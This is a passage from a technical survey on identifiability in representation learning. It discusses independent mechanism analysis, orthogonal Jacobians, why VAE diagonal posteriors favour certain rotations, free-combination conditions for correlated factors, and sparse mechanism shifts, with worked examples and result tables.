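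The two observed variables must be dependent. Suppose the angle is uniform and the radius has the distribution that makes x₁ and x₂ independent Gaussians. The Darmois construction then only rescales x₁ and x₂, so its contrast is zero. The radius and the angle are also independent and have zero contrast. Gresele and colleagues acknowledge that identifiability fails in this case.

The theorem also allows a Darmois solution to be correct. If z₁ and z₂ in the shear are uniform between 0 and 1, the percentile of x₁ is z₁ and the percentile of x₂ given x₁ is z₂, so the Darmois solution is the true one. Its contrast is 0.35. A learner that requires orthogonal columns would reject this solution, because the shear's columns are not orthogonal.

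The other threat is the rotation from the impossibility theorem, which converts the latents to Gaussians, rotates them and converts them back. The guarantee against it covers fewer generators, because it requires the generator to be conformal. A conformal generator preserves all angles, so it acts locally like a rotation with an equal stretch in every direction. The polar map is not conformal, because the columns of its Jacobian have different lengths. For conformal generators, the rotated solution has a positive contrast if the rotation mixes at least one non-Gaussian latent with others, instead of just moving it onto another axis.

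The small square shows why the latent must be non-Gaussian. Suppose its horizontal and vertical positions are independent and uniform, and the observation is the position itself. Converting a uniform variable to a Gaussian stretches values near the ends of the range more than those in the middle. At the position (0.5, 0.8), the stretches in the two directions differ, so after a 45-degree rotation the columns of the new generator meet at about 70 degrees. At (0.5, 0.5), the stretches are equal and the rotated columns stay at right angles, so that point alone can't distinguish the new generator from the original. Averaged over all positions, the contrast is about 0.31. If the positions were Gaussian with equal variances, the stretches would be equal everywhere and the contrast would be zero for every rotation.

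### Tests on generators that obey the rule

Gresele and colleagues tested these predictions with uniform latents and random Möbius transformations, which combine shifts, rotations, scalings and inversions in a sphere. These maps are conformal and therefore satisfy the IMA rule exactly. The models were normalising flows, which are invertible neural networks that give the probability of each observation.

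In the first experiment, the researchers restricted the flows to triangular Jacobians so that the flows would learn Darmois solutions. For 1,000 random generators in two dimensions, every learned solution had a contrast clearly above zero. Fifty generators in each of two, three, five and ten dimensions gave the same result. So did 50 random variants of the polar map, though the smallest contrast there was only 0.01. A small estimation error in a real model could easily hide a gap of that size.

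They also tested generators that break the rule, using 20 random neural networks at each depth from two to four layers, all with five latents. The true generator's contrast grew with the number of layers but was still typically lower than that of the Darmois solution. A low contrast can therefore point towards the true solution even when the rule holds only roughly. According to *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2023), *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* also found that the method recovers the latents under mild violations of the rule.

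Another experiment used the contrast for training. The flows, now with unrestricted Jacobians, maximised

E[log p(x)] − λC,

where C is the average contrast. Gresele and colleagues trained 50 models for each of λ = 0, 0.5 and 1, in both five and seven dimensions. Most models fitted the data well at every value of λ. Those with λ above zero recovered the true latents better, as measured by the correlation between true and learned variables and by a comparison of Jacobians, and there was little difference between 0.5 and 1. The unpenalised flows did worse than FastICA, a standard method for linear mixtures, even though the true generators were nonlinear. The penalised flows did better than FastICA.

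Every true generator in this experiment satisfied the rule by design, so the result shows that orthogonality can select the right solution when it holds, but not whether it holds for real data. The rule is also hard to test at scale, because the computation needed for the penalty grows with the cube of the number of dimensions. Even a seven-dimensional flow took more than six hours to train.

### Should independent mechanisms be orthogonal?

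The main argument for the rule is that the influences will be nearly orthogonal in a space with many dimensions if their directions are independent and every direction is equally likely. The cosine of the angle between two such directions in m dimensions is typically about 1/√m. For a picture with 10,000 pixels this is 0.01, which puts the angle within about a degree of 90°.

Ghosh and colleagues made the argument precise for observations with more dimensions than there are latents. They replace log |det J| in the contrast with ½ log det(JᵀJ), which measures the same volume when J is not square. For a linear generator with d latents, m observed variables and random columns, with m much larger than d, the probability that the contrast exceeds δ is at most

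exp(2 log d − κ(m − 1)δ²/d²),

where κ is a constant. For fixed d and δ, this falls exponentially as m grows. They also give a bound for nonlinear generators that they assemble from random linear pieces.

The random-direction argument depends on having more observed variables than latents. With two latents and two observed variables, random columns have an average contrast of log 2, or 0.69, twice that of the shear. With five of each, the average is 2.45. Any two columns are then closer to right angles, but there are more pairs, and the earlier columns leave few dimensions free for the last ones. With 10,000 observed variables and five latents, the average is about 0.0005. The argument is thus weakest in the setting of the original theorems and experiments, which have as many latents as observed variables.

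The influences of real factors on a picture are not random directions, so having many pixels does not guarantee that they are orthogonal. Suppose a lamp fills a fifth of a picture in which everything reflects light equally well. Making the lamp's surface more reflective brightens only the lamp, while turning up the room's light brightens the whole picture. The cosine between the two influences is √0.2, which gives an angle of 63 degrees and an IMA contrast of 0.11. A camera with more pixels would not change the angle, because the lamp would still fill a fifth of the picture. Yet the lamp's paint and the room's light come from mechanisms that neither inform nor influence each other. The ICM principle can therefore hold while the IMA rule fails, which is a reason to consider criteria that do not require right angles, such as those of Matthes and colleagues.

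The rule also depends on the units of the observation. Doubling x₁ in the polar example changes the columns to (2 cos θ, sin θ) and (−2r sin θ, r cos θ), whose dot product is no longer zero. At an angle of 45 degrees, the contrast rises from 0 to 0.22. Turning up one microphone at the cocktail party could break the rule in the same way, even though the speakers have not moved and their voices are still independent.

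Gresele and colleagues also describe violations, such as a concert hall where architects tune the acoustics to the stage so that every listener hears all the performers about equally well. This makes the performers' influences on the audience more alike, which brings the columns of the Jacobian closer to being parallel. Such tuning violates the spirit of the ICM principle, so the rule should fail there. The lamp is a harder case because it involves no tuning.

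There is also an argument for the IMA rule from information theory. Suppose the distributions of several independent latents change at once, and relative entropy measures the effect on the observations. Under the IMA rule, the total effect is the sum of each latent's separate effect. But relative entropy stays the same when the same invertible function is applied to both distributions, so the effects of independent latents add up whatever the angles between the columns, including in the shear. The argument is therefore weak support for orthogonality in particular.

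### How far orthogonality identifies the factors

Even where the rule holds, it may hold for more than one set of factors. For example, a bright bar on a dark background can be described by the positions of its left and right edges, a and b. Moving one edge does not affect the pixels at the other, so a and b have orthogonal influences. The bar can also be described by its centre and width. Moving the centre shifts both edges in the same direction, and changing the width shifts them in opposite directions. If both edges are equally sharp, these influences are also orthogonal. Choosing between the two descriptions therefore requires another criterion, such as which pair is statistically independent.

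Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, proved that independence is enough to identify the latents when the generator is conformal. If there are three or more latents, at most one is Gaussian, and their densities meet a mild smoothness condition, the latents are identifiable up to order, sign, shifts and one common scale. With two latents, the theorem instead assumes that each varies over a bounded interval, where its density is bounded and never zero.

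The proof for three or more latents relies on the rigidity of conformal maps. When the observation has as many dimensions as there are latents, a theorem of Liouville shows that the only conformal maps are Möbius transformations, which are fully described by a modest number of parameters. The results also cover observations with more dimensions, where many more conformal maps exist. A conformal generator must respond equally strongly to every latent at each point, which is a strong assumption for factors such as a lamp's colour and position. Buchholz and colleagues relax this by letting each latent have its own nonlinear scale, under an additional condition that excludes certain Gaussian cases.

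For orthogonal generators in general, they proved only local identifiability, which concerns alternatives close to the true solution. The polar example with Gaussian observations shows what a distant alternative can look like. Some other restrictions on the Jacobian do not guarantee even local identifiability. Requiring the generator to preserve volume, for example, does not exclude rotations of Gaussian latents, because those rotations also preserve volume.

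Ghosh and colleagues extended the two results on false solutions to observations with more dimensions than the latents, again for conformal generators, and left full identifiability open. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) has since proved full identifiability for more general orthogonal generators under further conditions.

A weaker rule requires orthogonality only between groups of latents. In *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence*, Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) divide the latents into content, which several domains share, and style, which varies between them. For handwritten digits, the content might be which digit it is and the style its colours. The influences of content must be orthogonal to those of style, but influences within the same group need not be orthogonal to each other. The two groups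 may be statistically dependent. If the domains differ enough in style, a model that matches the distribution of each domain recovers the content group even without the orthogonality condition. Adding that condition allows the model to recover the style group too. Each group is identifiable only as a whole, so the latents within it may still be mixed.

Timilsina and colleagues also analyze what happens when the angles deviate from 90 degrees. The content remains identifiable, but the learned style may retain traces of it. The bound on these traces depends on the sine of the deviation, and exact orthogonality removes them. Approximate orthogonality therefore still has some value for this task. They also estimate the penalty from random probes of the Jacobian, which makes it practical to compute for high-resolution images.

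### Why a VAE can prefer one rotation

Variational autoencoders have no explicit penalty on the angles between columns, yet some of the models that Locatello and colleagues trained disentangled their factors. One explanation is that the shape of the encoder's output distribution unintentionally imposes such a penalty. A standard VAE assigns each picture a Gaussian distribution, called the posterior, with a diagonal covariance matrix. The posterior can therefore be wide along one latent axis and narrow along another, but it cannot tilt relative to the axes.

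To see the effect, let the cloud have centre μ and variance vⱼ along axis j. Let the decoder be nearly linear across the cloud, with Jacobian columns Jⱼ, and let s² be the variance of the noise that the model assumes in each pixel. Random movement along axis j then adds vⱼ‖Jⱼ‖²/2s² to the reconstruction error. The relative entropy from the prior adds ½(vⱼ − log vⱼ − 1), which is large when the cloud is very narrow. The encoder therefore does best with a narrow cloud where the picture is sensitive to the latent and a wide one where it is not. The best variance is

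vⱼ = 1/(1 + ‖Jⱼ‖²/s²),

and with this choice the two costs add up, over all the latents, to

½ Σⱼ log(1 + ‖Jⱼ‖²/s²).

Suppose two latents move the picture in perpendicular directions, one with length 3 and the other with length 1, and s is 0.1. The loss term for these lengths is ½(log 901 + log 101), or 5.71. If the decoder uses latents rotated by 45 degrees, both columns have a squared length of 5, and the term rises to log 501, or 6.22. The centres can rotate along with the latents, so the rest of the loss stays the same and the total is lower with the original axes. Those axes allow a cloud that is narrow in the sensitive direction and wide in the other, whereas the best cloud with the rotated axes is round.

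If the encoder's Gaussians could have full covariance matrices, the loss would be ½ log det(I + JᵀJ/s²), which is 5.71 for both decoders. Restricting the covariance to be diagonal therefore adds 0.51 to the loss for the rotated decoder and nothing for the decoder with orthogonal columns. As s shrinks, this added loss approaches the IMA contrast, which is log(5/3), or 0.51, for the rotated decoder. In this limit, training a VAE resembles training with the penalty of Gresele and colleagues at λ = 1.

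Michal Rolínek and colleagues drew attention to this effect in 2019. Simon and colleagues credit formal proofs to *Embrace the Gap* (2022), by Patrik Reizinger and colleagues, and to a 2024 paper by Allen. In Simon and colleagues' account, a diagonal posterior makes the rows of the encoder's Jacobian orthogonal, so the Jacobian of a decoder that nearly inverts the encoder has orthogonal columns.

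The preference disappears when both columns have the same length, since a round cloud is then the best choice for any rotation. The calculation also assumes narrow clouds, so the link with the IMA contrast does not hold for a latent that the decoder does not use, whose cloud is as wide as the prior. Even where the loss has this preference, training may not find the preferred solution.

### Removing the diagonal posterior

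If the diagonal posterior matters, pressure towards independent latents should not be enough for disentanglement. Simon and colleagues point out that normalising flows can test this. When a flow maps data to independent Gaussian latents, maximising the likelihood minimises the relative entropy between the distribution of its codes and the prior. This relative entropy splits into the total correlation and the distance of each latent from its own prior. Both terms also appear in the VAE loss, but a flow has no posterior distribution around each code, so nothing favours orthogonal columns.

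The comparison of the models used synthetic data with six independent latents and orthogonal generators. The DCI disentanglement score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when each learned variable helps predict only one factor. The table gives averages with their spread.

| Model | Source of orthogonality | DCI disentanglement | Correlation with true latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | None | 0.15 ± 0.06 | 0.71 ± 0.05 |
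| VAE | Diagonal posterior | 0.48 ± 0.15 | 0.82 ± 0.09 |
| β-TCVAE | Diagonal posterior | 0.68 ± 0.17 | 0.89 ± 0.08 |
| Flow with IMA penalty | Explicit penalty | 0.89 ± 0.13 | 0.96 ± 0.05 |

The plain flow did worst of the four models even though its training penalises dependence, and adding the IMA penalty to the same kind of model gave the best result. The comparison between flows and VAEs is less controlled, since they differ in much more than their posteriors.

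In a second experiment, Simon and colleagues trained a β-VAE on two standard image collections, dSprites (flat shapes) and 3DShapes (objects in a simple room). They then replaced its diagonal Gaussian posterior with a flow, which can represent distributions of almost any shape, and kept the rest of the architecture and the training procedure the same. Each entry below is an average over ten random seeds.

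| Dataset | Score | Diagonal posterior | Flow posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3DShapes | DCI disentanglement | 0.53 ± 0.30 | 0.18 ± 0.04 |
| 3DShapes | Mutual information gap | 0.23 ± 0.18 | 0.06 ± 0.02 |
| 3DShapes | FactorVAE score | 0.84 ± 0.10 | 0.71 ± 0.08 |
| dSprites | DCI disentanglement | 0.19 ± 0.10 | 0.10 ± 0.03 |
| dSprites | Mutual information gap | 0.11 ± 0.07 | 0.04 ± 0.02 |
| dSprites | FactorVAE score | 0.65 ± 0.10 | 0.60 ± 0.10 |

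All five scores in the study fell on both datasets with a more flexible posterior. Such a posterior can match the prior more closely, so the scores should have risen if independence were the whole explanation. If the spreads are standard deviations, the drop in DCI is about 3.6 standard errors on 3DShapes and 2.8 on dSprites. The drop in the FactorVAE score on dSprites is only about one standard error and could be due to chance.

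On 3DShapes, the DCI scores with the diagonal posterior varied so widely that some runs probably did little better than those with the flow, whose scores were all low. We would expect this spread if the diagonal posterior favors the right axes but training often ends at a different solution. The spread is also consistent with the strong dependence on random seeds that Locatello and colleagues found.

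Independence still seems to matter. In the same study, the β-TCVAE, which penalises total correlation more directly, had a DCI score of 0.30 on dSprites, compared with 0.19 for the β-VAE. That gain is about as large as the loss from changing the posterior. Simon and colleagues therefore argue that VAEs disentangle through the two pressures together.

Switching to a flow posterior changes more than the angles, however. A flow posterior has more parameters, is harder to train, and can bend or split a cloud as well as tilt it. This may alter how much information the code carries about the picture. A flow posterior also has no ready-made centre to serve as the representation, and Locatello and colleagues had already found that centres and random codes can behave differently. Simon and colleagues report disentanglement scores for these models but not the angles between their decoders' columns,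 so it remains an inference that the posterior affects disentanglement through orthogonality. A Gaussian posterior with a full covariance matrix would be a sharper test, because it can tilt the cloud but cannot bend or split it.

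## Must factors be statistically independent?

Altitude and temperature are correlated, and so are many other factors that a representation should keep apart. Penalising dependence can push an encoder away from such factors, as Träuble and colleagues found in 2021. Without the penalty, something else must rule out mixtures of the factors. Researchers have proposed conditions weaker than independence for this, some about which combinations of values can occur and others about how each factor affects the observation.

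### Free combination

Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, give the example of cows, which usually stand on grass, and camels, which usually stand on sand. Animal and ground are dependent, but a cow can still walk onto sand. Roth and colleagues therefore assume only free combination, which means that every combination of factor values can occur, however rarely. The set of possible values, called the support, is then a product:

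supp(z₁, z₂) = supp(z₁) × supp(z₂).

Correlated factors can still combine freely, as independent factors always do, meaning that any value of one can occur with any value of the other. When two factors combine freely and each varies over an interval, their possible pairs of values fill a rectangle, even if most of the data lie along its diagonal.

Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, reached the same condition from causality. They show that features with no causal connections between them have a product-shaped support, provided that a positivity condition holds. The reason is easiest to see when two factors share a common cause c but do not affect each other, as in the definition of Suter and colleagues. For a fixed c the factors are independent, so

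P(z₁, z₂) = Σ_c P(c) P(z₁ | c) P(z₂ | c).

Positivity means that every value of each factor is possible for every value of c. Every term in the sum is then positive, so every combination can occur. Suppose half of all photographs come from pastures and half from deserts. In pastures, 90% of the animals are cows and 90% of the ground is grass. In deserts, 90% of the animals are camels and 90% of the ground is sand. Cows on sand then make up 9% of the photographs, compared with 25% if animal and ground were independent. Positivity fails for the 3D printers that can make certain shapes only in certain colours, so some combinations never appear in the data.

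Requiring factors to combine freely rules out many mixtures of them. Suppose the small square's horizontal and vertical positions, p and q, can take any pair of values from 0 to 1. Their sum ranges from 0 to 2 and their difference from −1 to 1, but when the sum is 2, the difference must be 0. The possible pairs of sum and difference therefore fill a diamond instead of a rectangle, however strongly p and q are correlated.

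### Penalising missing combinations

Roth and colleagues turned this condition into a training penalty. For two latents, one encodes a batch of pictures, takes the first latent from one picture and the second from another, and measures the distance from this combination to the nearest code in the batch. The penalty is the largest such distance:

max over combinations z of [ min over codes z′ in the batch of ‖z − z′‖ ].

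This is the Hausdorff distance between the codes and the set of all their combinations. It does not depend on how often each code occurs.

Suppose a batch shows the small square in all four corners of its range, and the code is (p, q). Every combination of a p and a q from the batch is also in the batch, so the penalty is zero, even if 98% of the pictures show the square in one of two opposite corners. Rotating the code by 45 degrees raises the penalty to 0.71, because the combinations then include the centre of the range, which is 0.71 from every code.

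A batch of 64 pictures with ten latents has about 10¹⁸ combinations of latent values, so Roth and colleagues apply the penalty to pairs of latents, which reduces the number to fewer than 200,000. They also keep an autoencoder's reconstruction error in the objective, because otherwise an encoder could reach zero penalty by giving every picture the same code.

They trained more than 20,000 models on three image collections. To correlate two factors during training, they weighted each pair of values by exp(−(z₁ − z₂)²/2σ²). They then tested the models on uncorrelated data. The table gives median DCI disentanglement scores, out of 100, for 3DShapes. The last column gives scores for models trained with one factor correlated with all the others.

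| Training objective | No correlation | One pair | Two pairs | Three pairs | One factor with all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 70.7 | 71.6 | 55.6 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Hausdorff penalty | 78.3 | 77.8 | 56.0 | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| β-VAE with Hausdorff penalty | 91.2 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 47.9 | 63.5 |
| β-TCVAE | 77.1 | 71.1 | 63.8 | 47.3 | 49.9 |
| β-TCVAE with Hausdorff penalty | 85.7 | 75.2 | 68.3 | 51.6 | 61.5 |

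Adding the penalty improved both older methods in every column, but their scores often remained low. On the other two collections, no method scored above 30 when factors were correlated.

The penalty can favor the wrong code when some combinations of factor values never occur. In the four-corner example, removing the pictures of one corner raises the true code's penalty from 0 to 1, while the rotated code's penalty stays at 0.71. If the opposite corner is also missing, the rotated code's penalty is 0, because one of its latents follows the position along the diagonal and the other never changes.

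The correlated training sets came close to this situation. For the correlated pairs, σ was 0.1 and the factors ran from 0 to 1, so opposite extremes were about 2 × 10⁻²² times as likely as equal values, and no real training set would contain them. This may partly explain why scores fell so far as more pairs became correlated, though they also fell for the methods without the penalty. The penalty still helped in these settings, so it seems to work even when some combinations of values are missing.

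Roth and colleagues also found that models with a lower Hausdorff distance on the training data tended to be more disentangled on the test data, although the link was weaker when the factors were strongly correlated. Such a score could help researchers choose between models without using labels, which Locatello and colleagues had found no reliable way to do.

### Why a rectangular support is not enough

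Roth and colleagues rely on the autoencoder's architecture to find the right axes and do not prove that the factors are identifiable. The first version of Wang and Jordan's paper contained an identifiability theorem for continuous encoders that keep the same information and whose latents have a bounded, product-shaped support.

Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2022) found a counterexample in *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning*. Two latents fill a square from −1 to 1 in each direction. A twist leaves every point more than 0.9 from the centre in place and rotates the others around the centre by an angle that grows towards the middle. With the settings illustrated in the paper, a point 0.45 to the right of the centre ends up almost directly below the centre. The twist is continuous and reversible, and the new latents fill the same square. If the old latents were uniform and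 independent, so are the new ones. Neither free combination nor statistical independence can therefore distinguish the old latents from the new ones.

Wang and Jordan responded with a second version that adds an assumption about how two alternative representations relate. Ghosh and colleagues find it unclear what this assumption means for the data-generating process. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) shows that bounded latents, even dependent ones, are identifiable up to order, shift and scale if every pair of them combines freely. The twist shows that no such result can hold for every generator, so free combination also needs a restriction on how the factors act.

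### Adding orthogonal influence

Independent mechanism analysis imposes one such restriction by requiring each latent to move the observation at right angles to the others. The twisted latents violate this requirement if the observation is the original position, because at the code (0.45, 0) they move it in directions only 32 degrees from parallel.

Simon and colleagues proved two theorems that combine orthogonality with a condition on the latent distribution. Both concern observations with many more dimensions than there are latents, and both assume the following:

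- The generator is invertible and real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it exactly around each point.
- The columns of its Jacobian are orthogonal everywhere.
- The possible latent values form a single region without holes.
- The generator remains well behaved at the ends of each factor's range, so that no factor loses its effect when another reaches an extreme.
- Varying several factors together brings in nothing that is absent when they vary one at a time.

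The first theorem also assumes that the latents are statistically independent and that at most one is Gaussian. The second replaces independence with the assumption that the latents can combine freely within a bounded region, meaning that their possible values fill a box after each latent is rescaled separately. The latents are identifiable in both cases, but the second theorem allows any correlation that leaves the box filled.

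Factors must also combine freely, because orthogonality alone can allow several descriptions. Simon and colleagues illustrate this with the position of a ball on a field. Its two Cartesian coordinates have orthogonal influences, and so do its distance and direction from the centre. On a rectangular field of 100 by 60 metres, the Cartesian coordinates combine freely, but distance and direction do not, because the ball can be 55 metres from the centre only near a corner.

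The bright bar is a similar case. It can be described by its two edges or by its centre and width, and the factors have orthogonal influences in both descriptions. If each edge moves freely within its own range, the widest possible bar has only one possible centre. Centre and width therefore can't be combined freely, so requiring free combination favours the edges.

### What the joint-variation condition excludes

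The proof depends on the last assumption on the list, which is the least familiar. If two models satisfy the other assumptions and fit the same data, then at each point the directions in which one model's latents move the observation are a rotated or reflected copy of the other model's directions. The proof has to show that this rotation or reflection only reorders the axes or reverses some of them.

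When the latents can combine freely, they fill a box in both models. A smooth map from one box to another must send edges to edges and corners to corners. In two dimensions, this forces the rotation to be a multiple of 90 degrees along the whole border, but it doesn't determine the rotation inside.

For example, an angle of p(1 − p)q(1 − q) radians is zero on all four sides of the unit square but 1/16 at the center. Starting from the corner (0, 0), the angle stays at zero when only p or only q changes, and it grows when both change. The joint-variation condition excludes this by requiring that if the rotation's derivatives of every order with respect to each single latent are zero at a point, its mixed derivatives there are zero too. The rotation is fixed along every edge that meets at a corner, so all its derivatives at that corner must be zero. Because the rotation is real-analytic, it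 is then constant everywhere.

Simon and colleagues use the ICM principle to defend the condition. They argue that an effect that appeared only when factors varied jointly would be a mechanism belonging to several factors together and to none individually. They regard the condition as a restriction on each model, but its mathematical form compares two models, so one cannot check it by examining the true generator alone. The condition also excludes the remaining alternatives by assumption and leaves open whether orthogonal generators that differ in this way exist.

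These theorems are stronger than the local identifiability that Buchholz and colleagues proved for orthogonal generators in general, but they require extra conditions. The polar map, for example, fails the condition on extremes because the angle has no effect when the radius is zero. Matthes and colleagues point out that without assumptions about the latent distribution, even generators that preserve all distances locally are identifiable only up to an affine map, which can still mix the latents. Simon and colleagues do make an assumption about the distribution, since free combination restricts which latent values can occur.

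### An experiment with 720 flows

To test the theorems, Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalising flows on synthetic data. The data had three, six or nine latents, which were either independent or dependent, and came from either conformal generators or more general orthogonal ones. The general generators applied nonlinear transformations, such as the polar map, to blocks of latents and then combined the blocks. For each combination of these settings, they trained 30 flows with the IMA penalty and 30 without it.

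All the flows fitted the data about equally well, but those without the penalty consistently failed to recover the true latents. The penalty improved recovery substantially, often making it nearly perfect, and the results were similar for independent and dependent latents. This is good evidence that statistical independence is unnecessary when the influences are orthogonal and the factors combine freely.

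However, Simon and colleagues typically drew a quarter of the points in the dependent data uniformly from the whole box to guarantee that every combination could occur. This made the data favourable in this respect, because rare combinations appeared far more often than in the strongly correlated data of Roth and colleagues. The models also had a built-in uniform component, which helped them satisfy the condition.

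Recovery was worse with nine latents. Some flows folded the latent region onto itself, which fitted the data well but violated the theorem's assumptions. Simon and colleagues added a penalty that keeps points near the boundary inside the expected region. The penalty requires some knowledge of that region, and they say training can succeed without the penalty but gets stuck more often.

### Mechanistic independence

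Matthes and colleagues do not require every combination of factor values to occur. Each factor need only be able to vary a little from any possible point, and the set of possible values must meet mild conditions such as having no gaps or holes. The distribution can otherwise be almost anything. A factor can also be a group of latents, such as all the properties of one object. The theorems then separate the groups but not the latents within a group, so an object's colour and position may remain mixed.

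In this approach, whether factors are independent depends on how they affect the observation. For example, a picture might show a ball and a box, each controlled by one latent. The ball's latent affects 400 pixels and the box's affects 900. The objects start apart, but then the ball moves partly in front of the box, and 40 pixels along the ball's outline show a blend of both.

| Criterion | What it requires | Objects apart | Partly occluded |
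|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint effects | No pixel responds to both objects | Holds | Fails |
| Mutual non-inclusion | Neither object's set of pixels contains the other's | Holds | Holds |
| Sparsity gap | Mixing the latents increases the total number of effects on pixels | Holds | Holds |
| Second-order separability | The picture is a sum of one picture per object | Holds | Generally fails |

We can check the sparsity gap by counting each latent's effects on single pixels. The two latents have 400 + 900 = 1,300 effects in total. Suppose a learner keeps the ball's latent and replaces the box's with a mixture of the two. Even if the two influences cancel at all 40 shared pixels, the mixture affects 1,220 pixels, which brings the total to 1,620. Now suppose the ball is made of glass and shares 250 pixels with the box. Perfect cancellation would reduce the total to 400 + 800 = 1,200, less than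 the true latents' 1,300. With one latent per object, the gap can fail in this way only when the objects share more than half of one object's pixels.

Mutual non-inclusion would still hold with 250 shared pixels, but would fail if the whole glass ball were in front of the box. This condition extends structural sparsity, from Zheng and Zhang's *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023). Structural sparsity requires that, for each latent, some set of observed variables has only that latent in common. For example, if one pixel depends on the ball and the box and another on the ball and a lamp, the two pixels share only the ball. Zheng and Zhang's corresponding theorem assumes independent latents, and Matthes and colleagues remove that assumption. Both versions also require the learned Jacobian to have no more non-zero entries than the true one.

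The separability criterion has versions of increasing order, which allow increasingly complex interactions. The second-order version requires the mixed second derivatives between objects to be zero, so the objects' contributions add up. Occlusion generally violates this because what the ball hides depends on where both objects are. The third-order version also allows one latent to multiply another. At each order, every factor must also have effects of that order that neither the other factors nor lower-order effects can reproduce. Disjoint effects imply all the other criteria. Higher derivatives take too much computation to use in practice.

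These results generalise work by Jack Brady and colleagues, who proved in 2023 that objects with disjoint effects are identifiable. Their 2024 paper, *Interaction Asymmetry*, allowed objects to interact, provided that parts of the same object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects do.

Every criterion also requires factors to be irreducible, meaning that they cannot be split further under the same rule. Suppose a picture contains a separate ball, box and cup, and someone treats the ball and box as one factor and the cup as the other. A learner could instead group the box with the cup, and its two factors would still affect different pixels. The correct answer is unique only if each factor is a single object. The proofs use irreducibility to rule out spreading one true factor over two learned factors, because the separate effects of the learned factors would split the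 true one.

The sparsity gap is too hard to optimise directly, so Matthes and colleagues tested a substitute from the 2023 paper. This penalty multiplies the strengths of each observed variable's responses to two factors, then adds up the products over all pairs of factors and all variables. In synthetic data with two, three or five factors, autoencoders trained with the penalty separated the factors reliably when few observed variables were shared between factors. As the overlap grew, training more often ended in a poor solution.

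### Diverse influences

Nguyen and Fu (2025), in *Diverse Influence Component Analysis*, propose a condition that allows every latent to affect every observed variable and doesn't require the Jacobian's columns to be orthogonal. It instead requires the rows to be sufficiently spread out, where each row lists how strongly one observed variable responds to each latent. Roughly, each latent must strongly raise at least one observed variable and strongly lower another, while the other latents affect those two much less. This requires at least twice as many observed variables as latents.

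Nguyen and Fu's method trains an autoencoder to maximise the volume of the decoder's Jacobian, measured by det(JᵀJ), while limiting the sum of absolute values in each row. To see why this selects the right axes, suppose the limit is 1 and there are two latents and four observed variables, with rows (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each row sums to 1 in absolute value, and det(JᵀJ) is 4. Rotating the latents by 45 degrees raises each sum to 1.41. The entries must then shrink to ±½ to meet the limit, which reduces the determinant to 1. Nguyen and Fu prove that if the latents' influences on the observed variables are diverse enough at every point, maximising the volume identifies the latents, whatever their distribution.

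In tests on synthetic data with two to five latents and 30 to 60 observed variables, the method recovered the latents better than autoencoders with an IMA penalty or a sparsity penalty. On the hardest mixtures with five latents, the average R² between true and learned latents was 0.87, compared with 0.53 for IMA and 0.60 for sparsity. With three latents, the method's R² fell from 0.90 with 40 observed variables to 0.64 with only five observed variables, and the sparsity penalty did better in the five-variable case. Nguyen and Fu designed the mixtures to satisfy their condition at least roughly, and they chose the settings using separate data with known latents.

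A test on simulated gene activity was less tailored to the method, because Nguyen and Fu could not build their condition into the simulator. It computed the activity of 178 genes from five regulating proteins, using a network of known interactions in mice. The condition plausibly held anyway, since such proteins activate some genes and repress others. Each learned latent matched one protein almost perfectly and was almost unrelated to the others. The sparsity penalty did much worse, perhaps because each protein influences many genes.

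### Testing the conditions on real scenes

All these guarantees depend on whether real factors meet the conditions. The lamp's paint and the room's light, which break the IMA rule, can combine freely but also break two other conditions. If the paint reflects a share ρ of light of strength L, the lamp's pixels have brightness ρL, and the rest of the picture has brightness proportional to L. The light affects every pixel that the paint does, so mutual non-inclusion fails. More light never darkens a pixel, so the diversity condition also fails.

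The lamp's brightness ρL and the brightness of everything else, by contrast, affect separate pixels. A learner that looks for disjoint effects would select this pair, even though the changes with separate causes are repainting the lamp and dimming the room. Third-order separability allows the product ρL, but this criterion is hard to use in practice.

Photographs of real scenes with known factors could show how common such cases are. Changing the paint, the light and the lamp's position one at a time, by small amounts, and subtracting the photographs would give estimates of the Jacobian's columns. Measuring the angles between the columns, the pixels they share and the spread of the rows would then test the conditions on the generator directly. A large collection of ordinary photographs with labelled factors would show which combinations of factors are missing.

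Simon and colleagues treat orthogonality as part of the definition of a factor, not as a property to verify in each dataset. As practical support, they cite successful image generation with an orthogonality penalty. But such a penalty can help even if orthogonality holds only roughly in the data, and the definition could select variables that nobody would want to change separately. Measurements on real scenes would show how often the factors the definition selects are ones people recognise and can change.

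## Do changes between environments reveal the mechanisms?

Orthogonal influence and free combination are conditions on a single collection of data. A second collection from another place or time, which researchers call another environment, offers a different kind of evidence, because the two may differ in only some of their mechanisms. Schölkopf and colleagues propose that a small change in a distribution usually affects only a few terms of its causal factorisation, which they call the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. If so, the right variables, and the right arrows between them, should be the ones that make changes between environments look sparse. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, include this idea among the assumptions they want to add to deep learning so that it copes better with new situations.

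The two simplified countries with the same physics, which differ only in the variance of altitude, show how the counting works.

| Factorisation | Quantity | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Mean altitude | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Causal | Variance of altitude | 300 | 100 |
| Causal | Slope of temperature on altitude | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Causal | Intercept | 60 | 60 |
| Causal | Leftover variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
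| Reversed | Mean temperature | 10 | 10 |
| Reversed | Variance of temperature | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reversed | Slope of altitude on temperature | −15 | −10 |
| Reversed | Intercept | 1,150 | 1,100 |
| Reversed | Leftover variance | 75 | 50 |

One of the two terms and one of the five numbers change in the causal factorisation, compared with both terms and four of the five numbers in the reversed factorisation.

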